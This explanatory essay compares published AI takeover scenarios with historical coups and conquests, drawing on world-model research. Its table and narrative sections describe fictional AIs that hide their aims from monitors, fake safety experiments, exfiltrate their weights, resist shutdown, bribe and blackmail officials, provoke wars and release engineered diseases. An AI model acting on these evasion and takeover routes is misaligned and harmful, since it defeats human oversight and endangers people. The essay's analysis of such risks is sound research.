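# AI takeover scenarios compared with how people have seized power

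## What it means for a takeover step to have a precedent

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems come to control human affairs against people's wishes. Takeover scenarios are published accounts, some fictional and some argumentative, of how this could happen. Much of what the AI does in them is familiar from the history of coups and conquests, such as raising money, hiring people, bribing, persuading, and taking over infrastructure. Some of it is unfamiliar, such as acting in a thousand places at once, which no human conspirator could do. We can separate the two by asking, for each action in a scenario, whether people have done it before. The result bears on a dispute about how AI systems work, specifically whether they could put a takeover together from what they have already learned or would have to work out something new.

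### Models, agents and copies

Language models are programs that predict text, a small piece at a time. Models differ mostly in their weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Developers set the numbers in stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, most of which people wrote. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model tries tasks and the training software adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. Then the learning mostly stops. New information can change a released model's input, but the weights stay as they are. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed complain about this in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview.

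An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many actions, using tools such as a browser or a command line. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness". The harness is ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, calls its tools, tracks its progress and repeats the loop of acting and observing until the task is done.

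A copy is one running instance of a model. Many can run at once from the same weights, and this is where comparisons with people start to strain. Holden Karnofsky estimated in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay from 2022, that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. (The estimate assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036 and would cost far more to train than to run.)

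### Habit or simulation

Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) covers a lecture in which LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow. An agent with a world model can plan by predicting what several possible actions would lead to, which is counterfactual simulation, and then choosing among them. LeCun said that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions.

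Talking to Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton said that language models "have the ability to predict what a person would say." In his view, they cannot predict what will happen. His objection is that a model learns from text what a person did in a certain situation, but not what happened as a result. He treats mathematics as a separate case because its rules are known in advance and a system can plan with them.

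Neither man was talking about takeovers in those remarks, but they can easily be applied to them. No AI has ever taken over human affairs, so no text records how to do it. Any plan would be new, and the only way to judge a new plan without trying it is to simulate its consequences. A system that runs on habits learned from text cannot do that, so it cannot plan a takeover.

This argument is about competence and gives little reassurance about accidents. In the same lecture, LeCun said that acting without predicting consequences "might be dangerous". His lack of worry has another basis. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he blamed that year's rogue-agent incidents, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, on badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained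 the agents.

Even if the sceptics are right about new plans, one can reply that a takeover plan doesn't have to be new, because people have already done and written about each of its steps. LeCun made part of this argument himself in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), where he said that most people don't invent their plans but have seen others use them or been told how. He said that someone who had never heard of airplanes probably couldn't work out how to get from New York to Paris, and added that language models can certainly produce plans at that level.

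The reply holds only under several conditions. Every step the plan needs must have a precedent detailed enough for somebody to act on, and the model must have absorbed that precedent in usable form. The model must also put the steps in the right order under conditions that no precedent fits exactly, since a bribe offered a week early is a different act from the same bribe offered on the day. If the plan depends on even one step that no one has ever taken, and nothing familiar can stand in for it, the model has to work that step out, which again raises the question of whether it can simulate consequences. The reply therefore covers the whole takeover only if the plan can avoid such steps or training has supplied them some other way.

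The sceptics' premise that language models have no world model is also in doubt. The usual counterexample is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. As van Duijn and colleagues recount, researchers could reconstruct the full board from the model's internal activity, and when they edited that internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited one. A model trained on Manhattan taxi rides did much worse. It predicted the next turn almost perfectly but failed when researchers introduced unlikely detours, and the street map they reconstructed from its predictions was full of impossible streets.

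The textbook explains this by how much of a domain the training data covers. An Othello model trained on random games passed coherence tests that a model trained on championship games failed, because random play reaches every part of the game and good play does not. Writing about human affairs covers only what people found worth describing, and leaves a model with "a collection of partly inconsistent sketches". This is a problem for the reply, because the written record of coups and conquests is presumably selective in the same way.

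A mathematical result pushes the other way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Let *P* be the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Let *n* be the number of sub-goals in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can then recover an estimate of *P* whose error is bounded:

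$$|\hat{P}-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to give the agent either-or goals. Each choice it makes is evidence of which option is more likely to succeed, and enough choices give a close estimate of a transition's probability. For a transition that happens half the time, the estimate is off by at most 0.1 if the agent handles 51 sub-goals as well as any agent could. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best one, the maximum error rises to about 0.14.

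The theorem implies that an agent that finishes long and varied jobs has a world model of the environment where it does them, so its record is evidence of what is inside it. But the proof assumes that the environment is finite, that its rules don't change, and that the agent observes all of it. (*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions and extends the result to less general agents.) Richens and colleagues also showed that no world model can be recovered from the choices of agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. The guarantee is also weak for rare events, where the estimate can be wrong by a large multiple of the true probability. An agent could therefore do well at nearly everything without learning the consequences of an act that rarely succeeds, such as seizing power.

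*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models act from habit or by simulating outcomes, though it is small. It placed three open models in a text-based household game, where an agent might have to find a CD and look at it under a lamp. At each of 1,590 decision points, the model predicted what four candidate actions would lead to, then scored them. Its own predictions did not meaningfully help, changing accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.1 points. True outcomes from the game raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, so the models could use foresight when it was given to them.

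Over whole games, however, one model's success rate rose from 81.3% to 90.3% when it simulated first, even though two thirds of the objects it imagined were not there. A note that only repeated what the agent had already seen raised the rate by 6 of those 9 points. Chen and Chen conclude that a simulation mostly restates the agent's existing beliefs at the moment it has to choose.

These models were fairly small and looked one step ahead in a toy household environment, so the result doesn't establish what the strongest agents do. Still, it suggests that an agent can manage with poor simulation if it already knows enough about its situation. That supports the reply only for steps that have a precedent. Agents' foresight may also improve. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) documents the weakness, but the experiments in *Internalizing the Future* (2026)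 hint at a remedy. Agents trained only on the format of looking ahead learned to imitate foresight without predicting reliably. Training worked better when it first built the predictive ability and then rewarded its use.

### Grades of precedent

A step has a full precedent if there is a documented case of people doing the same thing to gain or hold power. The Chilean coup of 1973 is a full precedent for officers secretly agreeing to turn the armed forces on the government they serve. A step has a partial precedent if people or machines have done something similar for another purpose, at another scale or under different conditions. Stuxnet, the computer worm that reportedly disabled 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, is only a partial precedent for disabling infrastructure through software, because it damaged a nuclear programme but did not put anyone in power. A step is unmatched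 if a search finds no human precedent.

Both examples appear in Chin (2025), *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, which pairs whole events instead of steps. Chin matches sudden loss of control to AI with the Chilean coup, because in both an established system falls quickly to a deliberate opponent who coordinated in secret, and the change is hard to prevent or reverse. The obvious difference, Chin notes, is that humans carried out the entire coup. The match is weaker still when the events are compared step by step. In Chin's own takeover pathway, the AI creates bioweapons, builds drones and causes human extinction, and nothing in the account of the coup corresponds to these steps. Two events can have the same outline even if few of their steps match, so a grade has to apply to a single step.

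### Done, described, practised

There are three separate questions about a takeover step: whether a person has done it, whether anyone has described it in writing, and whether a model has practised it in training. People on both sides of the dispute confuse them. Sceptics wrongly infer that a model cannot have learned a step if nobody has done it, and their opponents wrongly infer that a model has learned a step if people have done it.

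People do many things that text hardly records. LeCun's examples are climbing down stairs and standing up from a chair, which people can't convey in words. Conspirators also leave gaps in the written record, but they do so by keeping quiet about what they do.

Text also describes things nobody has done. In Karnofsky's essay, AIs recruit human allies, who rent servers and buy property for an "AI headquarters" that officially belongs to a person. This was pure speculation in 2022, and it has been on the public web since, where anyone collecting pretraining text could find it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that training data contain extensive descriptions of actions and their consequences, so Sutton is not quite right that text leaves out how the world responds to actions.

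However, a model may be able to describe how to do something without being able to do it. Van Duijn and colleagues cite models that could correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme but then failed to apply it. Practice in reinforcement learning can close that kind of gap, even for tasks that no person has ever performed. Sutton's objection to learning from text applies less here, since he recommends learning by trying things and seeing what works.

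### How finely to state a step

Each step's grade for precedent depends on how specifically the step is described. The same act in a scenario can be described as "gain resources", which always has a precedent, or as "steal money to rent processors on which the thief's copy will run", which has none because no thief has ever had a copy. Anyone can therefore make a takeover look ordinary by describing it more generally, or unheard-of by adding detail. With enough detail, even a bribe has no precedent, because nobody has bribed that official with that sum on that date.

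This report states each step the way someone deciding to take it would have to state it. It includes a detail if changing that detail would change what the person has to do, and leaves it out otherwise.

"Gain resources" is too vague to count as a step, because nobody can act on it without first deciding what to get and how. "Steal money" is more specific, but the thief still has to decide how much, in what form and by when, and those answers depend on what the money is for. A rebel who has to pay soldiers needs cash every month until the fighting ends. An AI that rents processors to run a copy of itself needs a form of payment the server company accepts, and has to keep paying indefinitely because the copy stops running if the payments stop. The description of the step should therefore include its purpose, and with that purpose included, the AI's theft has no full precedent. The description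 can leave out the victim's name, because replacing one victim with a similar one doesn't change the plan.

An AI that steals money, rents computers with it, and runs a copy of itself on them has taken three actions, and each can be graded separately for precedent. People have long stolen money, and they rent computers every day, so copying itself is the only one of the three without a precedent. Grading the actions separately is reasonable, but it misses that the plan connecting them is also new. No human criminal has had a reason to think of stealing money to pay for a second copy of themselves, because people can't be copied.

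A model might not have to think of this step itself either. Karnofsky had already written in 2022 that AIs could earn money, rent more hardware and run more copies of themselves. So the step has been described, apart from the theft, though no person has done it. Whether a model has practised it depends on what its developers put into training, where moving files to another computer and starting a program there are routine tasks.

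## What the AI does, step by step, in the published scenarios

At least five published scenarios describe an AI's actions in enough detail to break into steps. The oldest is Karnofsky's 2022 essay in Cold Takes, whose appendix sketches how AIs no smarter than people could escape shutdown. Three more came out in 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want AI development halted, tells the story of an AI named Sable. AI 2027, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a detailed forecast with two endings, and AI takes over in the "race" ending. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* follows an AI named U3 through what Clymer, an AI safety researcher, calls "my worst nightmare".

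The newest scenario is AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on the group's own AI 2027. Its main changes are that the leading company has close rivals and that the company's AI fights back when people try to shut it down.

The table compares the five scenarios, with rows roughly in the order the AI acts, though Karnofsky gives examples rather than a sequence. The Sable column mostly follows SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which retells the plot chapter by chapter.

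| Kind of step | Sable | AI 2027 | Clymer | Karnofsky, Cold Takes | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hide its aims | Thinks in a form its monitors can't read; holds back its best work | Sabotages research that could expose it; controls what overseers see | Fakes the results of safety experiments | AIs behave well and wait for an opening | Deletes incriminating logs; casts suspicion on the AI that is testing it |
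| 2. Shape later models | Plants thoughts for training to reinforce; overwrites a smaller model's weights | Designs a successor loyal to itself | Engineers pass on its memories, and its aims with them | None given | Steers research so that its successors share its goals |
| 3. Get a copy out | Steals its own weights | Stays in its company's data centres | Lets a foreign spy take a copy | Breaks into servers, or has allies rent them | Lets Chinese hackers take a copy; later leaks its weights to everyone |
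| 4. Get money and computers | Theft, fraud, blackmail, freelance work | The company hands over its computers | Remote jobs, trading, scams | Trading, inventions, rented servers | Governments run it on their own computers |
| 5. Get people to act for it | Bribes researchers; works through proxies | Advises officials; directs factory workers | Shell companies with unwitting staff; criminals and cult leaders | Promises, deception, threats | Helps criminal and terrorist groups |
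| 6. Win over the powerful | Influences lobbyists | Lobbies and trades favours | Blackmails officials' aides; later demands surrender | Threatens political leaders and company heads | Offers governments protection from American dominance |
| 7. Deal with other AIs | Sabotages rival companies | Makes a secret pact with the Chinese AI | Replaces rivals with imitations | AIs everywhere coordinate | Merges with the Chinese AI; bargains with the American one |
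| 8. Set people against one another | Divides researchers from their companies | Exploits the race between America and China | Forges intelligence and starts a war | None given | Spreads anti-American propaganda |
| 9. Gain physical force | Robots replace dead workers | Armies and factories come under its direction | Builds hidden bases and an army | Builds robots or takes over existing ones | Runs some countries' weapons; plants back doors in others' |
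| 10. Use a weapon of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | One option | Prepares but does not use one |
| 11. Outcome | Extinction | Extinction | A few survivors under glass domes | AIs overpower humanity | A settlement that divides up space |

Most of these entries could come from the story of a human conspiracy, but the conspiracies would be very different. Sable mainly steals and swindles, while the AI in AI 2027 gets most of what it needs by being useful.

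### Leaving the company, or staying

Sable's story starts with an overnight test in which its developer, a fictional company named Galvanic, runs it on 200,000 processors to solve hard mathematical problems. Galvanic has installed alarms that should go off if Sable thinks about escaping, but during the night Sable develops new ways of thinking that the alarms don't recognise. It also knows that Galvanic will train it further the next day, strengthening whatever thoughts contributed to its answers. So while it works on the problems, it keeps repeating thoughts that it wants its later versions to have.

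AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the makers of a video version, quotes parts of the book. In one passage, the AI, Sable, leaves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem still open when the book appeared, unproved because a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants". The company Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers, whose copies start working together. The copies steal the eight-terabyte file of Sable's weights and keep one copy running where nobody monitors it.

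In AI 2027, an AI named Agent-4 never tries to leave its company, OpenBrain, because as long as people trust it, they keep giving it more responsibility, including the design of its successor. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging safety work, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 does most of the political work.

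In Clymer's scenario, U3 first takes over its company's computers from within. It uses this access to corrupt safety research, so that good methods for reading an AI's thoughts look worthless and bad ones look like breakthroughs. It prepares a cover story that blames an outside hacker. U3 is also in charge of security. To spread, it lets security lapse and puts a compressed copy of itself within reach of an Israeli informant.

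The Agent-4 of the 2026 story does much the same and lets Chinese hackers succeed. AI Futures Project explains why. An AI that stole its own weights would have few computers, no alibi if the escape failed and no powerful ally, and a theft by China would solve all three problems. (Agent-4 does send itself to some cryptocurrency farms and cloud providers later, after the Chinese company has also decided to stop running it.)

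These choices affect which skills the AI needs. Sable must get a huge file past its owner's defences and find somewhere to run it. U3 and the later Agent-4 mainly have to let thieves past the defences at the right moment, and the thieves supply the computers.

Other AIs are also an obstacle in four of the stories. Sable corrupts rival companies' training runs, stirs up scandals about them and introduces subtle flaws into chips, but it cannot reach some military laboratories. U3 breaks into data centres and replaces competing models with imitations that share its goals, but leaves the best-defended ones alone. Agent-5 makes a pact with its Chinese counterpart. In the 2026 story, Agent-4 and the Chinese AI combine hundreds of thousands of copies into one organisation so that neither can betray the other, which AI Futures Project compares to a "corporate merger".

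### Money and helpers

Once outside, Sable needs its own computers, and it gets 2,000 processors through some mix of stealing cryptocurrency, defrauding banks, blackmailing people and diverting capacity from existing server farms. Over the next two months it raises money and recruits people. According to SuperSummary, it takes freelance jobs, using generated video to get through the interviews, and swindles vulnerable people. It befriends isolated people and uses human proxies to set up social-media personas. One intermediary places advanced robots for it in a remote barn. Sable also bribes researchers and funds laboratories abroad.

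U3 earns money in similar ways, and within a few months it has the equivalent of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors scattered around the world. But it recruits people differently, by founding biotech companies with real boards and employees. The employees take instructions through earpieces and think they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, so U3 doesn't have to bribe them.

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky's AIs can reward their allies with inventions or instructions for making money. Some of the allies would know they were working for AIs. He imagines the AIs telling people, as any rebel leader might, that they will probably end up in charge and will then treat their helpers better. He adds in footnotes that an AI might be able to rent a server without an ally, since cloud companies don't usually ask customers to appear in person, and that AIs could coordinate by opening email accounts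 and writing to each other.

Sable has to commit crimes to get its first 2,000 processors, whereas Agent-5 gets far more through a series of management decisions. OpenBrain is already running 400,000 copies of Agent-5 before Agent-5 starts advising politicians, and by mid-2028 the AI has complete control of the company's computers. High pay attracts the factory workers it needs, and it directs them through their phones and augmented-reality glasses.

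### Officials and armies

In AI 2027, Agent-5 gains political power by lobbying. It starts with OpenBrain's oversight committee, making sure that reassuring evidence turns up and alarming evidence doesn't. Soon powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders talk to it for hours a day. It slants its advice and gives them useful hints, such as that a certain senator might support their agenda if they worked with her on something she wants. It mostly follows the rules and would blackmail a stubborn official only if it were extremely sure of getting away with it. It could plausibly launch an open coup by then, but it decides against one because people could probably still switch it off.

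Next it persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI persuades Beijing of the same about the United States. Both countries rush to put their AIs in charge of weapons and factories. The AIs then propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor will replace them both. The successor's real purpose is to carry out the bargain between the two AIs, though people believe it wants humanity to flourish.

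In Clymer's scenario, U3 can't wait for governments to adopt it, so it gets them to fight each other. It messages an assistant in the Chinese leadership's compound, asking for a memo about an invasion of Taiwan. The assistant leaves the memo in the office named in the message, and a CIA informant collects it. U3 feeds China similar lies about an American attack. Finally, it imitates a commander's voice and orders an American ship to strike. Clymer compares the result to the Spanish conquest of South America, in which the conquistadors turned native peoples against each other.

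After the United States orders it shut down, the later Agent-4 leaks its weights and openly approaches leaders in several dozen countries. It claims that Washington turned on it for refusing to serve American dominance, and warns that countries without its help will fall behind. It also tells the more corruptible leaders that it can help them personally. More than a dozen countries, including India, Brazil and Russia, start using it.

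Even so, Agent-4 and its Chinese partner estimate their chance of taking over at only 10%. They fail to provoke a war large enough to improve those odds, so they bargain with the leading American AI, which is loyal to people. The Chinese AI gets half of outer space, and Agent-4 and the American AI get a quarter each. The American AI's quarter goes to the United States and its allies. This is the only one of the five scenarios in which the AI settles for less than a takeover.

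The weapon stage is similar wherever the AI carries it out: engineered diseases kill people in enormous numbers.

In three of the stories the AI also offers help with a problem it has secretly made or worsened, much as a protection racket does. Agent-4 strengthens criminal gangs, and governments then use it to fight crime. Sable causes a pandemic, and people use every available processor to run one of its models in search of cures. U3 offers vaccines and food to governments that surrender, and Russia accepts.

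### How much the stories leave open

Many entries in the table are too general to count as steps. SuperSummary lists several ways Sable might have stolen its weights and several crimes that might have paid for its processors, without settling on any of them. Karnofsky says in Cold Takes that his appendix only gives examples. In Clymer's scenario, the false request for a memo is much closer to a full step because it has a message, a recipient, a place to leave the document and someone waiting to collect it.

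The vaguer entries match history more easily, and the detail tends to run out where the AI would have to do something difficult.

### What the authors say about their choices

In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, among plausible scenarios". They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story would have gone straight to superintelligence, skipping the months of fraud and bribery. They consider that entirely plausible, but thought readers would find a faster story less believable. They also wanted to show how many options an escaped AI would have, which helps explain why the plot offers so many alternatives.

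The website's list of answers, If Anyone Builds It, says the authors chose the setup "Because it's plausible and easy to write." They could have made everyone more careful, so that a much smarter AI escaped much later. But its answer to *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* says that this would have been less realistic and harder to write, and that they kept Sable relatively unintelligent for as long as possible.

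According to *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, If Anyone Builds It shows Galvanic taking real precautions so that readers won't attribute Sable's success to cynicism about AI companies.

In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, If Anyone Builds It suggests that if people blocked the routes in the story, the AI could start a religion or buy robots and build a secret laboratory. But "perhaps most likely of all", it would find a channel that nobody can anticipate today. The book's coda therefore treats the details of the story as illustrations and only the ending as a prediction.

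AI 2027 instead aims to give a best guess at what will happen, based on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It deliberately leaves out an AI that can talk anyone into anything, partly because even a superintelligence might not be able to do that and partly because such claims make readers sceptical. It says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. The main reason, according to its shorter summary, is that deploying the AI widely was "what the humans wanted to do anyways".

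The claim about the lobbyist covers only political skill. Agent-5 still has to give better advice than any human, design weapons and run an industrial boom. Before that, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 had to work out how to build a successor with the right goals. An AI with only a lobbyist's level of skill in every area couldn't do all this. But if AI 2027 is right, the political part needs no methods that lobbyists don't already use.

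Clymer interrupts the story of U3 to complain about how hard it is to write. Clymer was 22 at the time, had not seriously studied biology since high school, and "sifted through political plotting 101s" in search of moves for a superhuman villain. Clymer could have written that U3 was so intelligent that it simply won, but found that unsatisfying and wrote out the steps, while warning that the guesses were "probably wildly off". AI 2027 compares the same problem to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and it also gives concrete steps rather than an abstract claim that the AI would find a way.

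In a comment included by AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo calls the 2026 story "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but he takes it seriously because similar events happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. He also concedes that the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027 is flawed because Agent-4 lets people shut it down without a struggle. He finds Agent-4's behavior in the 2026 story more realistic. Most of what it does there is familiar from politics: it finds an ally, blames its enemy and looks for governments that will take it in.

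### How authorship affects the match with history

A step gets into one of these stories only if a human author can think of it and expects human readers to believe it. Both are more likely for things people have already done, so the stories match history closely partly because of how people write them. A real AI might take steps that nobody would have thought to include, and their absence from the stories is very weak evidence that a takeover wouldn't need them.

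The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario do what people would do, largely because of its premise. In Cold Takes, he gives the AIs roughly human abilities because he wants to show that they would be dangerous without superintelligence. He asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the Internet. The AIs differ from a human conspiracy mainly in their number and in running on servers.

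The same pressure may have shaped the video version of Sable's story. AI in Context lists eight of the main changes from the book. Seven concern how Sable thinks, remembers or influences other versions of itself, the eighth concerns the unproved Riemann hypothesis, and none concerns theft, fraud or bribery. The makers say they wanted a simpler story with an AI more like today's, and that the changes are no criticism of the book's realism. Still, the listed changes are mainly to the parts of the story least like anything a human criminal does.

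The five stories are also not independent. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, for conversations that inspired the story of U3. The 2026 scenario uses AI 2027's characters, and Kokotajlo and another co-author, Eli Lifland, helped shape it. Several of the stories have the AI exploit the rivalry between America and China, and this similarity may largely reflect discussions among a small group of people.

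However, authorship can't explain the whole match. AI 2027 claims that ordinary lobbying would be enough, and this could be true even though it also makes for a believable story. If governments and companies already want to give AI more power, the AI doesn't need a new way to take it. History can help test the claim, because people have often handed power to advisers, generals and companies and then failed to get it back.

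The unfamiliar steps in the stories deserve more weight than the familiar ones. The stories were meant to be believable, yet they include an AI that plants thoughts in its own training, one that builds a successor to serve its goals, and two that replace themselves with a joint successor. Copies of the AI matter in all five plots. One possible reason is that the takeovers wouldn't work without such steps. Another is that readers already know that software can be copied, so copying an AI is easier to believe than an unheard-of political trick.

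A scenario can also be believable without being tested against an opponent. Galvanic and OpenBrain fail to stop their AIs because the scenarios are written that way. The tabletop exercises behind AI 2027 partly correct for this, since other players can respond to what the AI does. But people play the AI in those exercises too, and they have the same human moves to draw on.

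## Earlier comparisons with conquests, coups and rogue states

Defenders fought back in real conquests and coups, unlike in the stories, so history is a better test of what a small group can do against a large one. Of the several writers who have compared AI takeover with such events, most compare it with a whole conquest or coup, and only a few pick out single actions that an AI could copy.

### Three small armies

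Five years before AI 2027, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argued that an AI would not need godlike technology to take over the world. Its evidence was three expeditions from the early 1500s.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. He gained allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule. The emperor gave him an audience in the capital, Tenochtitlán, and Cortés took him hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. A rebellion drove him out of the city in 1520. He came back the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native warriors, and won. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these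 allies.

Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He told the emperor that he came in peace, ambushed him at their meeting, and gave orders through him for months. Pizarro then killed him and ruled through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, usually had about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from enemies with more cannons.

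Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, despite four handicaps:

- It has a tiny share of the world's resources.
- Its technology and cunning are better than its opponents', but not by much.
- It knows very little about the place when it starts.
- Its members are fighting among themselves.

He applies this to AI by suggesting that the conflict might be between people with AI advisers and people without them, rather than between humans and robots. The people with advisers might win, and the advisers might end up as the real rulers. AI 2027 later told a similar story.

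In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave that June, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". In his account, the conqueror presents himself as the ruler everyone expects everyone else to accept. He beats one rival at a time, and each victory brings him allies for the next battle. Kokotajlo said that 98% of Cortés's army was native.

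This comparison matches whole conquests, but some steps of a conquest suit an AI much better than others. Recruiting peoples who resent a dominant power closely resembles what Agent-4 does in AI Futures Project's story, when it offers governments protection from the United States. Seizing an emperor suits an AI less well. Cortés and Pizarro each did it with armed men at close range, and none of the five fictional AIs takes a ruler captive. The closest they come is blackmailing officials' aides or threatening leaders from a distance.

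### Disease and luck

The main objection to Kokotajlo's essay, which Matthew Barnett and others raised in comments, is that disease was responsible for much of the Spanish success. Smallpox and other infections new to the Americas devastated societies there, so the Spanish were attacking empires that were already collapsing. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his lessons might apply only "In times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

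He replies that plague played no part in Afonso's success, and that even an empire that had lost 90% of its strength would still have been far stronger on paper than a few hundred Spaniards. The disagreement is largely about whether strength falls in proportion to population. If an epidemic also kills commanders and breaks the chain of command, a society that loses most of its people may lose nearly all its ability to resist.

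The order of events in Mexico supports Kokotajlo, at least for the first stage. Cortés captured the emperor before smallpox spread, so disease can't explain that success, though it may help explain his final victory. In Peru, plague and civil war came before Pizarro. Afonso is therefore the clearest case, but also the weakest precedent for a takeover, because he wanted ports rather than whole empires and had more support from home.

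If the caveat is right, an AI would need to wait for chaos or cause it. Sable and U3 cause it deliberately, Sable with a pandemic and U3 with a war. The conquistadors didn't plan the epidemics that helped them, so their conquests are at most a partial precedent for causing chaos on purpose.

Kokotajlo also denies that he picked three lucky men. He had not heard of Afonso when he began writing. He predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that a third such conqueror should exist, and found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. When an audience member at the talk asked about failures, he estimated that between six and a dozen other expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or similar causes. Cortés and Pizarro nearly ended the same way. The failed expeditions suggest that luck mattered, although they are not direct counterexamples because they didn't lose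 to empires.

### What Pizarro knew

Kokotajlo doesn't think that equipment alone explains the conquests. He imagines Cortés giving his weapons to 500 local warriors, training them expertly and leaving. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known it much better than Cortés did. He guesses that the Spanish and Portuguese also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from experience. The Portuguese had spent more than a century conquering ports and building forts around Africa, and the Spanish had conquered the Canary Islands. Pizarro presumably learned from Cortés, and more or less repeated his method of getting a peaceful audience with the emperor and then seizing him.

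Pizarro thus took power by following a precedent, but he didn't learn about it from a book. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that Pizarro was illiterate. He was already in the Americas when Cortés conquered Mexico, and could easily have learned the lessons by word of mouth. The commenter added that the Aztecs had writing and their emperor was kidnapped anyway.

A language model, by contrast, may have been trained on far more information about Cortés than Pizarro ever had, and it has much more information about modern societies than Cortés had about Mexico, but it lacks practice. Kokotajlo concedes that "no AI would be experienced with world takeover" and suggests that greater intelligence might give it the same benefits as experience.

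That may be true, but it would mean that precedent is not enough. An AI that replaces experience with intelligence has to work out what would follow from moves it has never made, and Sutton and LeCun say language models lack this ability. The conquests therefore can't settle the dispute. They show that people with modest advantages and relevant experience have seized enormous territories, but not whether reading about that experience would have been enough.

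### Coups and the people they need

Chin also compares AI takeover with a whole event, the 1973 coup in Chile. The governing coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36% in 1970 to 44% in March 1973. Six months later the armed forces overthrew it, and President Allende could do little to stop them from defecting. Chin finds it conceivable that an AI could organise something similar "through remote coordination". The comparison fails at an important step, because the Chilean officers already commanded soldiers, while an AI in a data centre would first have to get soldiers or armed machines to obey it.

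Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how a few people could use AI to seize a country. They argue that, until now, anyone staging a coup has had to convince soldiers to cooperate. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, but only when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Building a private army doesn't solve the problem, because it takes many people and a long time, and the government would notice.

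Advanced AI could remove the need for all these people. Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to get an automated force:

- A leader orders military AI systems to stage a coup, and they comply because their designers made them obey one person.
- Someone at an AI company has secretly made the military's systems loyal to him.
- Someone hacks the systems and takes control of them.
- A company or official uses AI to design and build a new force in secret.

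All but the last require the military to have already automated much of its force. The secret loyalties could pass down through generations of models. A chief executive would tell the company's AIs to make the next model loyal to him, that model would do the same to its successor, and eventually a loyal model would control weapons. In AI 2027, Agent-4 does something very similar when it designs Agent-5 to be loyal to Agent-4 itself.

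*AI-enabled coups*, a forum post announcing the research, describes the threat models for such coups and for AI takeover as "pretty similar". But the plotters start from different positions. Forethought is most worried about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, all of whom already have people or institutions under them. An AI with aims of its own would have to acquire that authority or use someone else's. It might use a human plotter's. Davidson and colleagues mention that deceptive AI systems could help a coup succeed and then seize power themselves.

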